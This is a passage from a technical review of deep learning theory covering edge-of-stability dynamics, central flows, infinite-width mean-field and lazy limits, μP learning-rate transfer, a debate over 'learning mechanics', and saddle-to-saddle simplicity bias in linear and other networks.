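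Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, showed that this feedback does not depend on a special choice of loss. Suppose training has moved a distance $x$ from a point $\bar w$ along the sharpest direction $u$. The gradient there is approximately

$$\nabla L(\bar w+xu)\approx\nabla L(\bar w)+x\,S\,u+\tfrac12x^2\,\nabla S$$

The second term produces the oscillation. Traditional analyses keep only the first two terms and predict divergence. The third term comes from the third derivatives of the loss and contains $\nabla S$, the direction in which sharpness increases fastest. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so this term lowers the sharpness, and its strength grows with the square of the oscillation's size.

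Damian and colleagues proved, under conditions they checked on standard networks, that training stays close to the path of an algorithm that lowers the loss while keeping sharpness at or below $2/\eta$. They assumed that the loss gradient keeps pushing sharpness up and that only one eigenvalue has reached the threshold, though in practice several often do.

In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) constructed a simple, fully solvable example in which gradient descent behaves this way, and proved that training ends with sharpness close to $2/\eta$. In many other simple problems, such as factoring a matrix, the final sharpness is often further from $2/\eta$.

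### The central flow

With several directions oscillating at once, the motion is often chaotic, and predicting individual steps is very hard. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, predict the average path instead. Averaging the gradient over the oscillations removes the $xSu$ term, because $x$ averages to zero, and leaves the term with $x^2$. For one oscillating direction, the average path follows

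$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\eta\left[\nabla L(w)+\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\nabla S(w)\right],\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{2\,\langle\nabla S,-\nabla L\rangle}{\|\nabla S\|^2}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the oscillation, which the training dynamics determine without tuning. Sharpness stays at the threshold, so the oscillation must be just large enough to cancel the loss's upward push on sharpness, and only one value of $\sigma^2$ does that. In the two-parameter example that value is 1, because $y$ holds steady on average when $x^2$ averages 1.

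When several directions are unstable, a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ replaces $\sigma^2$, and the flow descends the loss plus a penalty of $\tfrac12\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma H)$. Schmid and Murray's effective loss for mini-batch training has the same extra term, though the fluctuations there come from the choice of examples rather than from instability. Below the threshold, $\Sigma$ is zero and the central flow is the same as gradient flow.

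Geometrically, the equation means that at the threshold, the central flow removes the part of the gradient step that would raise sharpness and keeps the rest. In the two-parameter example, nothing remains of the step, and progress stops at $y=20$. A network has many other directions to move in, so its loss can keep falling. The learning rate therefore determines both how fast training goes and which parts of parameter space it can enter.

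Cohen and colleagues proved that the loss never rises along the central flow. The loss measured during training is higher and less steady, because the parameters sit on the valley walls. On average, it is higher by the total variance of the oscillations divided by the learning rate. In the two-parameter example, this excess is 1/0.1 = 10, so the average loss at $y=20$ is 0, compared with −10 on the valley floor. Lowering the learning rate at the end of a run removes much of this excess, so some of the sudden improvement at that point reflects earlier progress that the oscillations had hidden.

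### How well it predicts training

The central flow predicts a numerical value for each parameter, so experimenters can compare it directly with a training run. In one test, Cohen and colleagues trained a Vision Transformer, a Transformer for images, on part of CIFAR-10 with squared error. The largest eigenvalue reached the threshold around step 2,900 and the second largest around step 3,600. The training run stayed close to the central flow but moved far from gradient flow. The central flow also predicted the variance of the oscillation in each direction, even though the individual swings looked erratic. Its predictions held on several other architectures too.

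The predictions get worse as the learning rate becomes very large. Errors also build up when the loss has large spikes or when derivatives beyond the third matter. Both problems are more common with cross-entropy, the loss that language models use, than with squared error. All these tests used full-batch training, and the derivation is informal.

The same method explains some behaviour of adaptive optimisers. For RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, it shows two effects of the oscillations that are not visible in the update rule. The oscillations adjust the effective step size to the local curvature, and they steer training towards flatter regions, where it can take larger steps.

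### New derivations in 2026

Letting the learning rate $\eta$ go to zero, the usual way to justify a smooth approximation, cannot work here because the threshold $2/\eta$ then goes to infinity and training never reaches it. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, keeps the learning rate fixed and makes the valley's walls steep compared with its floor. The loss is $g+\varepsilon h$, where $g$ forms the valley, $h$ drives movement along it and $\varepsilon$ is small.

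The motion then separates into three timescales. The parameters cross the valley at every step, sharpness rises and falls over a cycle on the order of $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ steps, and movement along the valley takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ steps. For $\varepsilon=0.0001$, these timescales are 1, 100 and 10,000 steps. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the slow movement approaches the central flow. Berthier presents this convergence as a strongly supported conjecture, since the method does not bound the error. The method also assumes that the limiting path remains in the stable region, and he notes that one can construct losses for which it does not.

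Two other models represent the oscillation more directly, instead of averaging over it as the central flow does. *Rod Flow* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) treats two consecutive sets of parameters as the ends of a rod. It follows exactly from the update rule that the midpoint moves according to the average of the gradients at the two ends. The difference between the ends flips sign at every step, so no simple smooth equation can describe it, but its product with itself changes gradually. Expanding these equations for a short rod gives the central flow's equation for the average path.

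In tests started after the first turbulent phase at the threshold, Rod Flow was more accurate than the central flow on a convolutional network and somewhat less accurate on a fully connected network and a small Transformer. Both matched real training far more closely than gradient flow did.

Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, models that turbulent phase directly. The model tracks the centre of the oscillation, its direction and its size $x$, with

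$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\left(S-\frac2\eta\right)x$$

The central flow assumes that sharpness never passes the threshold $2/\eta$, while in Edge Flow this limit emerges from the equations. Because the oscillation takes time to grow, sharpness in Edge Flow first overshoots $2/\eta$ and then swings around it in shrinking amounts, as in real training. The central flow does not reproduce this overshoot, but both models tracked the rest of the run well in a comparison on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images.

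Edge Flow also suggests ways to prevent or reduce the loss spike at the start of the oscillations. In a small network, simulating the centre's movement in finer steps removed the spike without changing how sharpness stabilised. Starting with a larger oscillation made the spike smaller because the correction began sooner. Marion proposes that a little noise along the sharpest direction might steady large training runs, but nobody has yet shown this.

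### Momentum and mini-batches

Practical optimisers often use momentum, which adds a fraction $\beta$ of the previous step to the current one and changes the limit on sharpness. Polyak's basic form raises the limit to $(2+2\beta)/\eta$. With a learning rate of 0.1 and $\beta=0.9$, the limit is 38 instead of 20. Nesterov momentum, which evaluates the gradient slightly ahead of the current position, lowers the limit to about 13.6 at the same settings. In the 2021 experiments, sharpness rose to the predicted limit for each method and levelled off.

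Adam rescales each parameter's step, so the relevant curvature is that of a rescaled Hessian. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, 2022) reports that the largest eigenvalue of this rescaled Hessian typically settles at $38/\eta$ in full-batch training with the usual momentum setting of 0.9. This limit is ten times the one for Polyak momentum because Adam multiplies each new gradient by 0.1 before adding it to the running average. Similar effects appear with mini-batches, especially large ones.

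For plain SGD, the sharpness of the full loss does not always settle, and no known formula predicts its level from the learning rate and batch size, though larger learning rates and smaller batches both keep it lower. Cohen and colleagues describe an experiment by Jastrzębski and co-authors that supports the idea that the oscillations help limit sharpness. When SGD could not move along the sharpest direction, sharpness rose further than usual.

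A more suitable measure for SGD looks at the curvature that each batch's own step encounters. If a batch has gradient $g_B$ and Hessian $H_B$, a step changes the loss on that batch by approximately

$$-\eta\,\|g_B\|^2+\tfrac12\eta^2\,g_B^\top H_B\,g_B$$

The batch loss rises when $g_B^\top H_B g_B/\|g_B\|^2$ exceeds $2/\eta$. Batch sharpness is the average of this ratio over batches. In the line-fitting example, the ratio for the first batch is 11.7. At a learning rate of 0.2 the limit is 10, and the batch loss rose from 10 to 17.7. The loss fell at a learning rate of 0.05, where the limit is 40.

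Cohen and colleagues found a related balance in SGD runs. In expectation, an update sometimes raised the training loss and sometimes lowered it, but a smaller step or a larger batch would have lowered it consistently. This suggests that SGD also adjusts to a limit set by its step size and noise. A complete theory would have to cover both sources of fluctuation.

### Do flat solutions generalise better?

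If large steps keep training in flat regions, and flat solutions generalise well, the edge of stability would help explain generalisation. Some evidence supports this explanation, including Keskar and colleagues' comparison of batch sizes and Blanc and colleagues' results on label noise. Cohen and colleagues note that some tasks need a large learning rate for good test results, although the best results usually also need small batches. But changing the learning rate or batch size affects more than sharpness, so these comparisons do not isolate its effect.

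Sharpness alone cannot determine test error, because networks that compute the same function can differ in sharpness. For example, the model $f(x)=abx$, trained with squared error on one example with input 1 and answer 1, fits perfectly whenever $ab=1$, and all these solutions give the same output for every input. Their sharpness is $2(a^2+b^2)$, which is 4 for $a=b=1$ and about 200 for $a=10$ and $b=0.1$. In networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, multiplying any hidden unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number also leaves the function unchanged. A network that generalises well can therefore be made arbitrarily sharp without changing its test error.

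One reply is to compare functions by the flattest set of weights that represents each one. If the correct answer in the example is $c$ instead of 1, every solution has a sharpness of at least $4|c|$. A learning rate of 0.1 limits sharpness to 20, so it rules out every solution with $|c|$ above 5, however the weights are balanced. The learning rate can therefore restrict which functions a network learns as well as which parameters represent them. Whether it rules out functions that generalise badly depends on the data. In this example, it would prevent training from settling on the right answer whenever $|c|$ is above 5.

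Flatness can also conflict with another traditional sign of a simple solution, a small parameter norm (the overall size of the weights). The two agree in the squared-error example, where sharpness is twice the squared norm, but under cross-entropy a flatter solution can have larger weights. For a classifier with a single weight $w$ and the loss $\log(1+e^{-w})$ on a correctly labelled example, the curvature is about 0.105 at $w=2$ and 0.00005 at $w=10$. Both classifiers make the same decisions, but the one with the larger weight is far flatter. Similarly, in the 2021 experiments on real networks, sharpness under cross-entropy usually fell late in training as the networks became more confident. Weight decay counteracts this effect by penalizing large weights.

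The evidence supports the conclusion that large steps strongly influence which solution training reaches. Flatness may correlate with how well a network generalises in particular settings, but it is not a general explanation for good generalisation. Cohen and colleagues did not claim that sharpness affects generalisation.

### Why sharpness rises in the first place

Self-stabilisation explains why sharpness stops at the threshold, and the central flow predicts what happens next, but neither explains why sharpness rises to the threshold. Researchers have proved progressive sharpening for a two-layer network and demonstrated it in simplified regression models, but in 2026 Regis and Chewi still listed its cause as unexplained. Simon and colleagues accordingly class the edge of stability with simple empirical laws, such as Hooke's law for springs.

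In the 2021 experiments, sharpness rose less when the task was easy, the network was shallow or the layers were wide. In one standard infinite-width limit, the Hessian barely changes during training, and progressive sharpening disappears.

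## What becomes predictable as networks get wider

The width of a layer is the number of units, or neurons, in it. A wider network has more parameters, but its overall behaviour can be easier to predict. Theorists study this by letting the width go to infinity. The resulting limit depends heavily on the factor that scales the network's output, and one choice of that factor gives a limit without most of what makes deep learning interesting.

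### The network as an average over neurons

Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, studied a network with one hidden layer of $N$ neurons whose output is an average:

$$f(x)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma(x;\theta_i)$$

Here $\theta_i$ holds the parameters of neuron $i$, and $\sigma(x;\theta_i)$ is its contribution. Suppose the neurons start with independent random parameters, and their contributions for some input have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. The output is then typically about 0.2 from zero with 100 neurons and about 0.02 with 10,000. Individual neurons vary just as much in the wider network, but their differences mostly cancel in the average, so the output's typical distance from zero shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of neurons.

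This cancellation might not survive training, because every neuron responds to the same errors and so they stop being independent. To see why it does survive, write out the expected squared error on new data:

$$\mathbb E[y^2]+\frac2N\sum_i V(\theta_i)+\frac1{N^2}\sum_{i,j}U(\theta_i,\theta_j)$$

The function $V(\theta)=-\mathbb E[y\,\sigma(x;\theta)]$ is low when a neuron's output correlates with the correct answer $y$, and $U(\theta,\theta')=\mathbb E[\sigma(x;\theta)\,\sigma(x;\theta')]$ is high when two neurons produce similar outputs. Training moves each neuron down the slope of $V(\theta)$ plus the average of $U(\theta,\theta_j)$ over all the neurons. The rest of the network therefore affects a neuron only through an average, and in a network of 10,000 neurons, each one has a weight of 1/10,000 in that average.

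For large $N$ and small steps, the density $\rho$ of neurons in parameter space follows a deterministic equation. With a constant step size it is

$$\partial_t\rho=2\,\nabla\!\cdot\!\big(\rho\,\nabla\Psi\big),\qquad \Psi(\theta)=V(\theta)+\int U(\theta,\theta')\,\rho(d\theta')$$

The same kind of equation describes a cloud of particles drifting down a landscape $\Psi$ that changes as they move. Physicists call this a mean-field description. The approximation is good when $N$ is much larger than the number of parameters per neuron. The proof assumes that training uses each example only once.

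Mei and colleagues checked the equation by training 800 neurons to tell apart two 40-dimensional clouds of points with the same centre but different spreads. The equation closely predicted how the distribution of weight lengths changed during training. They stress that such examples are not realistic.

At finite width, a network still fluctuates randomly around the mean-field path. *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) proved a central limit theorem for these fluctuations, and *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks* (2018) traced their $1/\sqrt N$ scale to the random starting parameters. *Law of large numbers and central limit theorem* (2022) covers mini-batch training with added noise. In these two-layer networks, two seeds therefore give different neurons but nearly the same function, and quadrupling the width roughly halves the typical difference between the functions.

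Training can follow a predictable path and still get stuck at a poor solution. The loss is a convex function of the density, which would normally rule out bad local minima, but it doesn't here because neurons move continuously and cannot jump between distant regions. Mei and colleagues proved that with added noise and a penalty on large weights, training generally reaches the minimum of a slightly modified loss, in a number of steps that does not depend on $N$.

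### How output scale separates lazy from rich training

The usual random starting weights amount to dividing the sum over neurons by $\sqrt N$ instead of $N$. This keeps the initial output about the same size as the network gets wider, but it changes how training works.

Suppose a network has 10,000 neurons and its output for some input needs to rise by 1. If the output is the sum of the neurons' contributions divided by 10,000, each contribution must rise by 1 on average, so the neurons have to change a lot. If the sum is divided by 100, the square root of the width, each contribution must rise by only 0.01 on average. These small changes add up because training coordinates them, whereas the random contributions at the start mostly cancel. With square-root scaling, the change each neuron needs goes to zero as the width goes to infinity.

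*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) named this behaviour lazy training. The loss falls substantially while the gradients of the outputs with respect to the parameters hardly change. In rich training, by contrast, the neurons move and adapt to the data.

They also showed that lazy training does not require a wide network. Take the one-parameter model $f=\alpha(w^2-1)$, which starts at $w=1$ with an output of 0, and train it toward a target of 3. With $\alpha=1$, $w$ has to reach 2, which doubles the slope of the output, $2\alpha w$. With $\alpha=100$, $w$ only has to reach about 1.015, and the slope changes by 1.5%. More generally, when a smooth model scaled by $\alpha$ starts with zero output, its parameters move a distance proportional to $1/\alpha$ over a fixed training time, and for large $\alpha$ its output stays close to that of a linear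 approximation.

In their main illustration, a small "teacher" network with three hidden neurons labels the data for a larger "student" network. Simon and colleagues reproduced it with a student of 200 neurons and two inputs, so each neuron's weights can be drawn as a point in the plane. The student's weights grew and clustered around the directions of the teacher's weights when the output multiplier was 0.1, but barely moved when it was 30, although the loss still fell.

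In a version with 100 input numbers, 1,000 examples and 50 student neurons, Chizat and colleagues found that test loss rose with larger starting weights until it levelled off at the loss of the linear approximation. When they varied the width, adding neurons eventually made test error worse with division by $\sqrt N$, but test error stayed close to zero with division by $N$. Whether a wider student generalised well therefore depended on this scale factor, which most descriptions of a network would leave out.

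### The neural tangent kernel

Lazy training is much easier to analyse, because the network stays close to its linear approximation around the starting parameters $\theta_0$:

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

This is linear in the parameters, though it can still be a complicated function of the input. Its training depends on the neural tangent kernel (NTK):

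$$K(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0)$$

The kernel measures how much a training step on input $x'$ changes the output for input $x$. In the line-fitting example, the gradient of $wx+b$ is $(x,1)$, so $K(x,x')=xx'+1$. Suppose the first step uses only the example (3, 7). The prediction is 3, so the slope of the squared error with respect to the prediction is 2(3 − 7) = −8. With a learning rate of 0.05, the output at $x$ rises by 0.05 × 8 × $K(x,3)$, which is 1.6 at $x=1$ and 12.4 at $x=10$.

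For a typical network the kernel changes during training, but in the lazy limit it stays fixed. With squared error and very small steps, the list $e$ of errors on the $n$ training examples then obeys

$$\frac{de}{dt}=-\frac2n\,K\,e$$

where $K$ is now the $n\times n$ table of kernel values. Each eigenvector of the table is a pattern of errors that shrinks exponentially, at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue. If every eigenvalue is positive, training error goes to zero whatever the labels are. That accounts for one half of the random-label experiment, at least for networks in this regime.

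The kernel also partly explains why trained networks generalize. Researchers can predict average test error from the kernel, the distribution of inputs and the function to be learned. The starting kernel is the same for true and random labels, but the predicted test error differs because the calculation includes the labels. Capacity measures could not provide this kind of data-dependent explanation.

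The approximation improves with width, as expected. *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compared trained networks of width 64 to 512 with the infinite-width kernel on a simple regression task with five input numbers. Wider networks followed the kernel's predictions more closely during training, and their test errors were closer to the kernel's.

### What the lazy limit leaves out

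A lazy network's features are its gradients at the random starting point. Training can reweight these features but cannot replace them. Simon and colleagues note that theorists disagree about how to define feature learning, but all agree that it requires at least some change in the hidden activations for a given input. This change vanishes in the lazy limit.

Chizat and colleagues tested how much this matters for image recognition. They multiplied the outputs of two convolutional networks by 10 million, which forced the networks into the lazy regime. They then trained the networks on CIFAR-10 and compared the results with those of ordinary training and of published linear methods that use fixed features.

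| Method | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, lazy | 55.0 | 56.7 |
| Wide VGG-11, lazy | 61.0 | 61.7 |
| Hand-designed features | not given | 82.3 |
| Random features | not given | 84.2 |
| Wide VGG-11, ordinary | 99.9 | 89.7 |
| Wide ResNet, ordinary | 99.4 | 91.0 |

The gap of around 30 points overstates the value of feature learning, because the lazy networks did not fit their training images. Some eigenvalues of the kernel were so small that training along the corresponding directions was extremely slow. Chizat and colleagues cite a specially designed linearised network that avoided this problem and reached 77.4% without data augmentation. That is still well below the ordinary networks, and the lazy versions of two standard architectures did worse than methods that learn no features.

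The lazy picture may describe some later stages of training better. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model, which starts from features the model has already learned, happens in a nearly linear regime. But the lazy picture cannot explain where those features came from.

### Transferring learning rates from small models to large ones

Theorists later extended the rich limit from two-layer networks to deep ones. Greg Yang and Edward Hu studied how to scale each layer's starting weights and learning rate with width so that training stays stable and still changes the network's output. They found that every scaling that meets both conditions leads to either a lazy limit or a limit in which features change. They recommended maximal update parameterisation (μP), which leads to the second kind of limit and lets every layer change as much as it can without making training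 unstable.

For hidden layers trained with Adam, μP divides the learning rate by the width (*Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures*, 2026). A rough calculation shows why. If a neuron has 100 inputs of size 1 and random weights of size 0.1, the random signs partly cancel and the weighted sum is about 0.1 × √100 = 1. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, and these moves are coordinated, so one step at a rate of 0.001 changes the sum by about 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. With 10,000 inputs, the same rate would change the sum by 10 and swamp its starting value. A rate 100 times smaller brings the change back to 0.1.

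If the steps have the same effect at every width, the best learning rate for a small model should also suit a large one. Simon and colleagues show results from Yang's group for Transformers of several widths trained on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The best learning rate fell as the models got wider with the standard set-up, but stayed almost constant with μP. Developers can therefore search for good settings on a small model and use them on a large one. Doing so also tests the theory, which predicts that these settings will work for large networks that nobody has yet trained.

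The theory does not fully explain why the test succeeds, because it describes what happens as width goes to infinity but not how quickly networks approach that limit. Suppose the best learning rate at width $N$ were $0.01\,(1+c/N)$, which approaches 0.01 as $N$ grows for any fixed $c$. With $c=10$, the best rate at width 1,000 would be almost exactly right for a much wider model, but with $c=10{,}000$ it would be about eleven times too high. The theory also takes width to infinity before dataset size, and real models are far from that limit because their widths are much smaller than their datasets.

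Proofs cover only simple cases so far. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) shows that in deep linear networks (which have no nonlinear units), the best learning rate settles at a non-zero constant as width grows under μP, but not under the standard set-up. For realistic networks, Simon and colleagues point to evidence that a few statistics of the network's curvature and other spectra stabilise quickly with width and roughly determine the best settings. That would fit with the edge of stability, where the learning rate and the sharpness are closely linked.

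Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) raise a more serious problem in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*. In many experiments, including language-model training, they found that μP's assumptions about how updates change internal representations held only briefly at the start. For the rest of training, weight decay rather than μP kept the updates comparable across widths. They conclude that μP mainly acts as a hidden form of warm-up, the common practice of starting with a low learning rate and raising it, and they could largely replace μP with a modified warm-up schedule. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) similarly notes recent findings that learning-rate transfer works mostly early in training unless developers also adjust weight decay.

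Transfer works, and infinite-width theory led researchers to it. But its success is weaker evidence for the theory than it first appeared, because a rule can give the right answer even when the conditions used to derive it hold for only a small part of training.

### The Discretization Hypothesis

Much of this work assumes that an infinite network is the right thing to study. Simon and colleagues call this assumption the Discretization Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones, as a weather simulation on a grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. A finer grid is more accurate but takes more computation. On this view, width and depth are like the grid's resolution, and learning rate, batch size and dataset size may be too.

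The hypothesis implies that finite size usually worsens performance while reducing the data, memory and computing needed. Falsifying it would require showing that finite size has a general benefit that nothing else can provide.

In a residual network, each layer adds a correction to a running total, so a very deep network resembles a continuous process. *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (2026) proves that, for linear networks, the difference from the continuous process shrinks as one over the square root of the number of layers, even after training. It also finds that the order in which width and depth go to infinity does not matter.

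The right limit is less clear for depth and dataset size. If a residual network has $L$ layers, dividing each correction by $L$ makes the running total change smoothly with depth, while dividing by $\sqrt L$ makes it behave like a random walk. Transformers scaled in these two ways reach qualitatively different solutions, and theorists do not yet know which limit is more important. With a fixed dataset, an infinitely large network can fit the data perfectly, so theorists cannot use this limit to study how loss depends on model size. Theories of scaling laws therefore often let data and parameters grow together, and their results can depend on the ratio between the two.

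A given finite network might therefore approximate many different infinite ones, and the hypothesis is hard to test until someone specifies which. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has made it precise or proved it. It is also hard to falsify. If finite batches or large steps turn out to help, a defender can look for an extra term that gives the infinite system the same benefit, and the work on full-batch training and central flows suggests that such terms often exist.

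### The dispute over "learning mechanics"

Infinite-width limits are one of five lines of evidence that Simon and colleagues offer for a coming theory of deep learning, which they call learning mechanics. The others are solvable toy models, simple empirical laws, a better understanding of training settings such as the learning rate, and similarities between networks trained in different ways. The theory would predict aggregate quantities, such as test loss or the statistics of hidden activations, for typical training runs. Mechanistic interpretability instead tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology.

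Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, replied in *Quick Paper Review* that he found the case for some such theory stronger than the case that it would be broad or useful. He said the field has mostly explained results that were already known. He accepted μP as the main exception, but argued that engineers could have found similar rules by experiment or with a toy model. He also reported that engineers he had talked to did not find academic theory useful for large language models.

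Chan also objected that the programme would provide less than a scientific theory of deep learning should. A theory of aggregates, he argued, would not reveal the algorithm that a particular network had learned, so nobody could use it to audit that network.

Simon and colleagues largely accept the limitation. They write that learning mechanics would be too low-level to settle questions of meaning by itself, and they leave particular algorithms to interpretability. They hope learning mechanics can help by making precise what researchers mean by a "feature" and by explaining how internal mechanisms form during training. The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as a theory. Thermodynamics is a theory of engines even though it cannot explain why one particular engine has broken down. But Chan's complaint still holds for anyone who wants to know whether a model has learned a dangerous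 rule, because that requires examining the particular model.

A commenter on the review suggested that the failure of sophisticated theory to connect with leading language models was evidence that the missing part was the structure of the data. Chan replied that the random-label experiment had already shown that data must matter, and that generalisation also depends on the learning system, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of data.

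A few days after the review, Chan partly changed his mind. He had associated infinite-width theory mainly with the neural tangent kernel, and had seen μP as the achievement of one exceptional researcher. On further reading, he found that μP built on earlier studies of how signals pass through random deep networks and on the two-layer mean-field work. He now saw a research tradition with cumulative progress and predictions that held up in practice, and said he would recommend it to mathematically inclined newcomers.

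His main reservation remains that the mean-field work does not address the problems raised by the random-label experiment and by Nagarajan and Kolter. He thinks theorists are still far from explaining why overparameterised networks generalise or which features they learn.

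## Why networks learn simple structure first

Infinite-width theory describes when a network's features change, but not which features it learns or in what order. Many networks learn a few strong, simple patterns first and finer detail later. Researchers call this simplicity bias, and in one kind of network they can calculate the order exactly.

### The deep linear network

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn, with no nonlinear units between them. The product of these matrices is a single matrix, so the network can represent only linear functions. But its training is nonlinear, because the update to each layer depends on the weights in the others. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved the training dynamics for a network with two weight matrices, $\hat y=W_2W_1x$.

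Consider a task with two examples. The input (1, 0) has the answer (2, 1), and the input (0, 1) has the answer (1, 2). The matrix that produces both answers is the sum of two simpler ones:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}=3\cdot\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+1\cdot\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The two parts are the modes of the task, and 3 and 1 are their strengths, or singular values. The mode of strength 3 represents what the examples have in common, since by itself it gives (1.5, 1.5) for either input. The mode of strength 1 represents the difference between them.

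The exact solution needs several assumptions. Training uses full-batch gradient descent on squared error with very small steps. The input numbers are uncorrelated and equally large on average. The starting weights are small, equally strong in both layers and already lined up with the modes. The modes then develop independently, and the strength $u$ that the network has given to a mode so far follows its own equation:

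$$\tau\frac{du}{dt}=2u\,(s-u)$$

Here $s$ is the mode's true strength, and the time constant $\tau$ is one divided by the learning rate. The factor $s-u$ is the remaining error. The factor $u$ appears because the gradient for each layer is proportional to the weights in the other, so a mode grows slowly while both are small. From a starting strength $u_0$, the solution is an S-shaped curve:

$$u(t)=\frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau}-1+s/u_0}$$

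A mode reaches half its final size at

$$t_{1/2}=\frac{\tau}{2s}\,\ln\frac{s-u_0}{u_0}$$

With a time constant of 1 and a starting strength of 0.001, this gives about 1.33 for the mode of strength 3 and 3.45 for the mode of strength 1.

| Time | Strong mode (final size 3) | Weak mode (final size 1) | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 9.99 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.007 | 7.98 |
| 2 | 2.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
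| 3 | 3.00 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 |

At time 2, the network outputs about (1.50, 1.45) for the first input and (1.45, 1.50) for the second. It has learned what the answers share, but its outputs for the two inputs barely differ.

Nothing in the equation changes suddenly, but the strong mode grows 750 times as fast when it is half learned as it does at the start, at a rate of 4.5 compared with 0.006. The climb from 10% to 90% of full size takes 0.73 units of time for the strong mode and 2.2 for the weak one, however small they were at the start. The wait before the climb is longer when a mode starts smaller. If both start at a millionth, the strong mode reaches half size at time 2.49 and the weak one at 6.91. Smaller starting weights therefore lengthen the plateaus in the loss without slowing the drops between them.

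The order in which modes are learned also depends on having two layers. A single weight matrix trained on the same examples from near zero would learn every mode to half its strength at the same time, t = 0.69.

Saxe and colleagues tested the formula on 32 items with 1,000 features each. Linear networks whose small random starting weights were not aligned with the modes followed the predicted curves reasonably well. A network with S-shaped (tanh) units did too, though Saxe and colleagues warned that this agreement probably depends on the task.

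### From one saddle to the next

In the two-mode example, the gradient is zero when the network has learned nothing and again when it has learned only the strong mode. Both points are saddles, meaning that the loss still falls in at least one direction away from them. Small starting weights put the network near the first saddle, and its path then passes close to the second. The gradient is small near a saddle, so training slows and the loss plateaus. Each time the network leaves a saddle, it learns another mode, and the rank of its overall matrix rises by one.

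In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) studied this path without assuming that the weights start lined up with the modes. They proved that, as the starting weights shrink towards zero, training leaves the origin along a path on which the network behaves as if it had one unit per layer, and arrives at a saddle of rank one. For networks with more than three weight matrices, they could guarantee this only with probability one half. They conjectured that the later steps follow the same pattern, so that training is a greedy search that tries rank one, then rank two, and so on until the network fits the data perfectly.

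Searching low-rank solutions first helps when the true answer has low rank. Jacot and colleagues trained networks to fill in a 30 × 30 matrix of rank 1 from 20% of its entries. Those 180 entries are enough in principle to recover the rest, because a rank-1 matrix of that size has only 59 free parameters. With small starting weights, test error approached zero. In the lazy regime, the networks produced matrices of nearly full rank that predicted the hidden entries no better than guessing zero for all of them.

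Starting from smaller weights strengthens the low-rank bias but slows training. In a network with two weight matrices, making the starting weights ten times smaller adds a fixed amount to the wait before the network learns its first component. With three matrices, the wait becomes about ten times as long, and with four, about a hundred times as long.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends the account beyond linear networks. It defines a function as simple if the architecture can express it with few units. Simple functions have low rank in a linear network and few kinks in a ReLU network. In a convolutional network the units are kernels (small filters slid over an image), and in a Transformer they are attention heads, which move information between positions in a text.

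They proved that, for all these architectures, any point where a narrow network stops learning is also a point where a wider one can stop, with the extra units copying others or doing nothing. They also proved that two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so the units stay identical and the network keeps behaving like a narrower one. Training that starts close to such a state can therefore stay near the best one-unit solution for a while before a second unit becomes useful.

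Units join one at a time for different reasons in different architectures. In linear networks the cause is the data, because strong modes grow faster, while in a simplified form of attention the cause is the random initial values. Zhang, Saxe and Latham illustrate the second case with the equation $dv/dt=v^2$, in which a small difference in starting size becomes a large one. If two units start at 0.0010 and 0.0009, the second is still below 0.01 when the first reaches 1.

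Simulations confirmed predictions based on this difference. Adding units hardly affected the plateaus in linear networks but shortened them in the attention model, because random starting values lie closer together when there are more of them. Making all the modes equally strong removed every plateau after the first in linear networks but did not remove the plateaus in the attention model.

Their analysis of the full path covers only two-layer networks and is partly heuristic. It also identifies cases where the pattern should fail. Networks with large random starting weights begin too far from any narrow solution, and tanh networks drift away from the one-unit saddle even when their weights start small. For deep ReLU networks, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, proved the weaker result that, along the fastest way out of the first saddle,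 the largest singular value of layer $\ell$ is at least $\ell^{1/4}$ times any other. This guaranteed factor is only 2 at layer 16.

### What mini-batch noise changes

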